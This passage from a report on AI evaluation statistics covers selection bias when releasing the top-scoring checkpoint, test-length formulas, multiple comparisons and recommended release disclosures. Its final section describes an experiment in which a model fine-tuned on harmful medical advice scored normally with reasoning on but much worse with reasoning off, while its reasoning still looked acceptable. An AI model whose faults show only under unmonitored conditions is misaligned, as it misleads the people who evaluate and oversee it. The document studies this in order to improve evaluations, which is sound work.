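Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on prompts for eleven models answering mathematics and law questions. On mathematics, with prompts found by random search, the best prompt's score was on average 3.1 points above their reference value. The average excess was 1.5 points when they used a single held-out half and almost zero when they used SIREN. Reporting the best score led to the correct conclusion about whether tuning had helped in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

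This comparison favors SIREN because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighting rule. At the setting used, the rule weights candidates almost equally. For example, two prompts that score 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. Much of the 3.1-point gap may therefore be a real difference between the best prompt and a typical one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap combines this difference with selection error. A developer who will release only the top candidate needs an estimate of that candidate's own performance. A single test on unused items provides one, as in Hu and Tang's audit.

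### How long the test should be

A developer can also limit the overstatement in advance by making the test long enough. Let σ be the SD of the score on one item and ε the largest acceptable overstatement. In the worst case, where all N candidates are equally good, each candidate needs

number of items = [k(N) × σ / ε]²

On a pass-or-fail test that a checkpoint passes 70% of the time, σ is about 46 points, so the running example's error SD of 3 corresponds to about 230 items. With 20 candidates, keeping the average overstatement to 1 point requires (1.87 × 46 / 1)², or about 7,300 items each. The same limit requires about 2,800 items each with 5 candidates and 13,200 with 100.

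If the candidates really differ, fewer items are enough. For 20 candidates, the earlier formula, (1 − r) × k(N) × SD of scores, gives the last column:

| Acceptable overstatement | Items each, if all are equally good | Items each, if true levels have an SD of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,800 | 750 |
| 1 point | 7,300 | 1,700 |
| 0.5 points | 29,300 | 3,700 |

Pilot results can improve the plan. To find how many tasks are needed, Xu and colleagues multiply their bootstrap correction by √N, where N is now the number of tasks, divide by the acceptable overstatement, and square the result. For SWE-bench Verified, this gives 631 tasks for an overstatement of 1 point and about 2,500 for half a point. With 173 models, the worst-case formula gives about 12,000 tasks for 1 point. The bootstrap estimate is much lower because the models answer the same tasks, so some of their errors cancel, and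 because few models are close to the top.

Giving every candidate a long test is wasteful for a developer who mainly wants an accurate score for the winner. Testing 20 checkpoints on 1,700 items each takes 34,000 runs. Testing them on 230 items each and then testing only the winner on 2,100 new items takes about 6,700, and the winner's score on the new items is unbiased, with an error SD of 1 point. The extra 27,000 runs do improve the choice of winner, raising its average true lead from 2.1 points to 3.3.

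A developer who wants to tell particular candidates apart should choose the number of questions based on the error in the difference between their scores. Verma recommends 500 questions for checkpoints that differ by 5 points, because the 95% range of a single score is then 4.4 points either way. But if the two scores have independent errors, the range for their difference is 6.2 points either way, which is more than the 5-point difference itself. Comparing the checkpoints question by question narrows this range if they tend to fail the same questions.

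Comparing many pairs can also produce false differences. Twenty candidates form 190 pairs, and if all the candidates were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% significance level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends one analysis that covers all the models, matches their results on each question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

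All these calculations use the number of independent items. Kaplan asked 30 questions per trait in six wordings each, but counted these as 30 items, not 180, because a model tends to answer different wordings alike. Anthropic's audit uses most scenario descriptions about twice, so its 4,100 sessions probably contain fewer independent items than sessions.

The number of questions needed also varies with the model and its settings. In Kaplan's study, 30 questions were enough to detect a shift in self-interest of about 3 points in a model that gave acceptable answers 95% of the time. For models that did so 63–85% of the time, the smallest shift that 30 questions could detect was 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a 5-point shift would have taken 50 to 140 questions. The judge accounted for only 2–16% of the variability, so a better one would hardly have helped. Most of the rest came from the models'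 own randomness.

### What a release report should state

A reader who sees only that a model scored 76.7 for honesty can't tell whether it was the only candidate or the best of 100. A release report should therefore state:

- how many candidates the developer compared, including abandoned ones, and how often each took the test
- the rule that selected the winner, and whether the developer fixed it in advance
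- the number of independent items, the SD of the random error and the reliability of the scores in this pool
- the winner's score on new items that played no part in the choice, with its margin of error
- the conditions of the test, such as the judge, the simulated user and whether the model reasoned before answering

For the running example, this could be as short as: "We compared 20 checkpoints from one run on 230 scenarios each and released the one with the highest score, 76.7 (error SD 3, reliability 0.31). On 2,100 new scenarios it scored 72.1, plus or minus 2." A developer can publish this without revealing the scenarios or the training recipe.

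### Errors that a new test repeats

All of these remedies address random error but leave persistent error in place. As Xu and colleagues write, "Debiasing a score does not validate its underlying metric." In the earlier pool where persistent errors varied as much as true levels, a retest on new items of the same kind would cut the winner's average lead from 7.7 points to 3.6, but half of the remaining lead would be persistent error.

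Finding such an error requires observing the trait in a different way. Kaplan trained copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on sets of medical advice with different shares of harmful answers. When the model reasoned before answering, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice looked almost the same as one trained only on correct advice. Its share of acceptable answers on self-interest was 1.2 points lower, well within the margin of error, and a second copy with another random seed gave a similar result.

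When Kaplan switched the reasoning off and asked again, the share of acceptable answers was 30 points lower than for the copy trained on correct advice. Measurements of the model's internal activity had also shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice increased. Reading the model's reasoning would probably not have exposed the problem, because the reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers.

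Whether the first result was an error depends on how people use the model. If it always reasons before answering, the reassuring score may be accurate. But operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and for them the score would be badly wrong. Kaplan tested small models with deliberately induced faults, so the size of the gap may not be typical of ordinary checkpoints. Asking more questions with reasoning switched on would only have given a more precise estimate of the same small difference.
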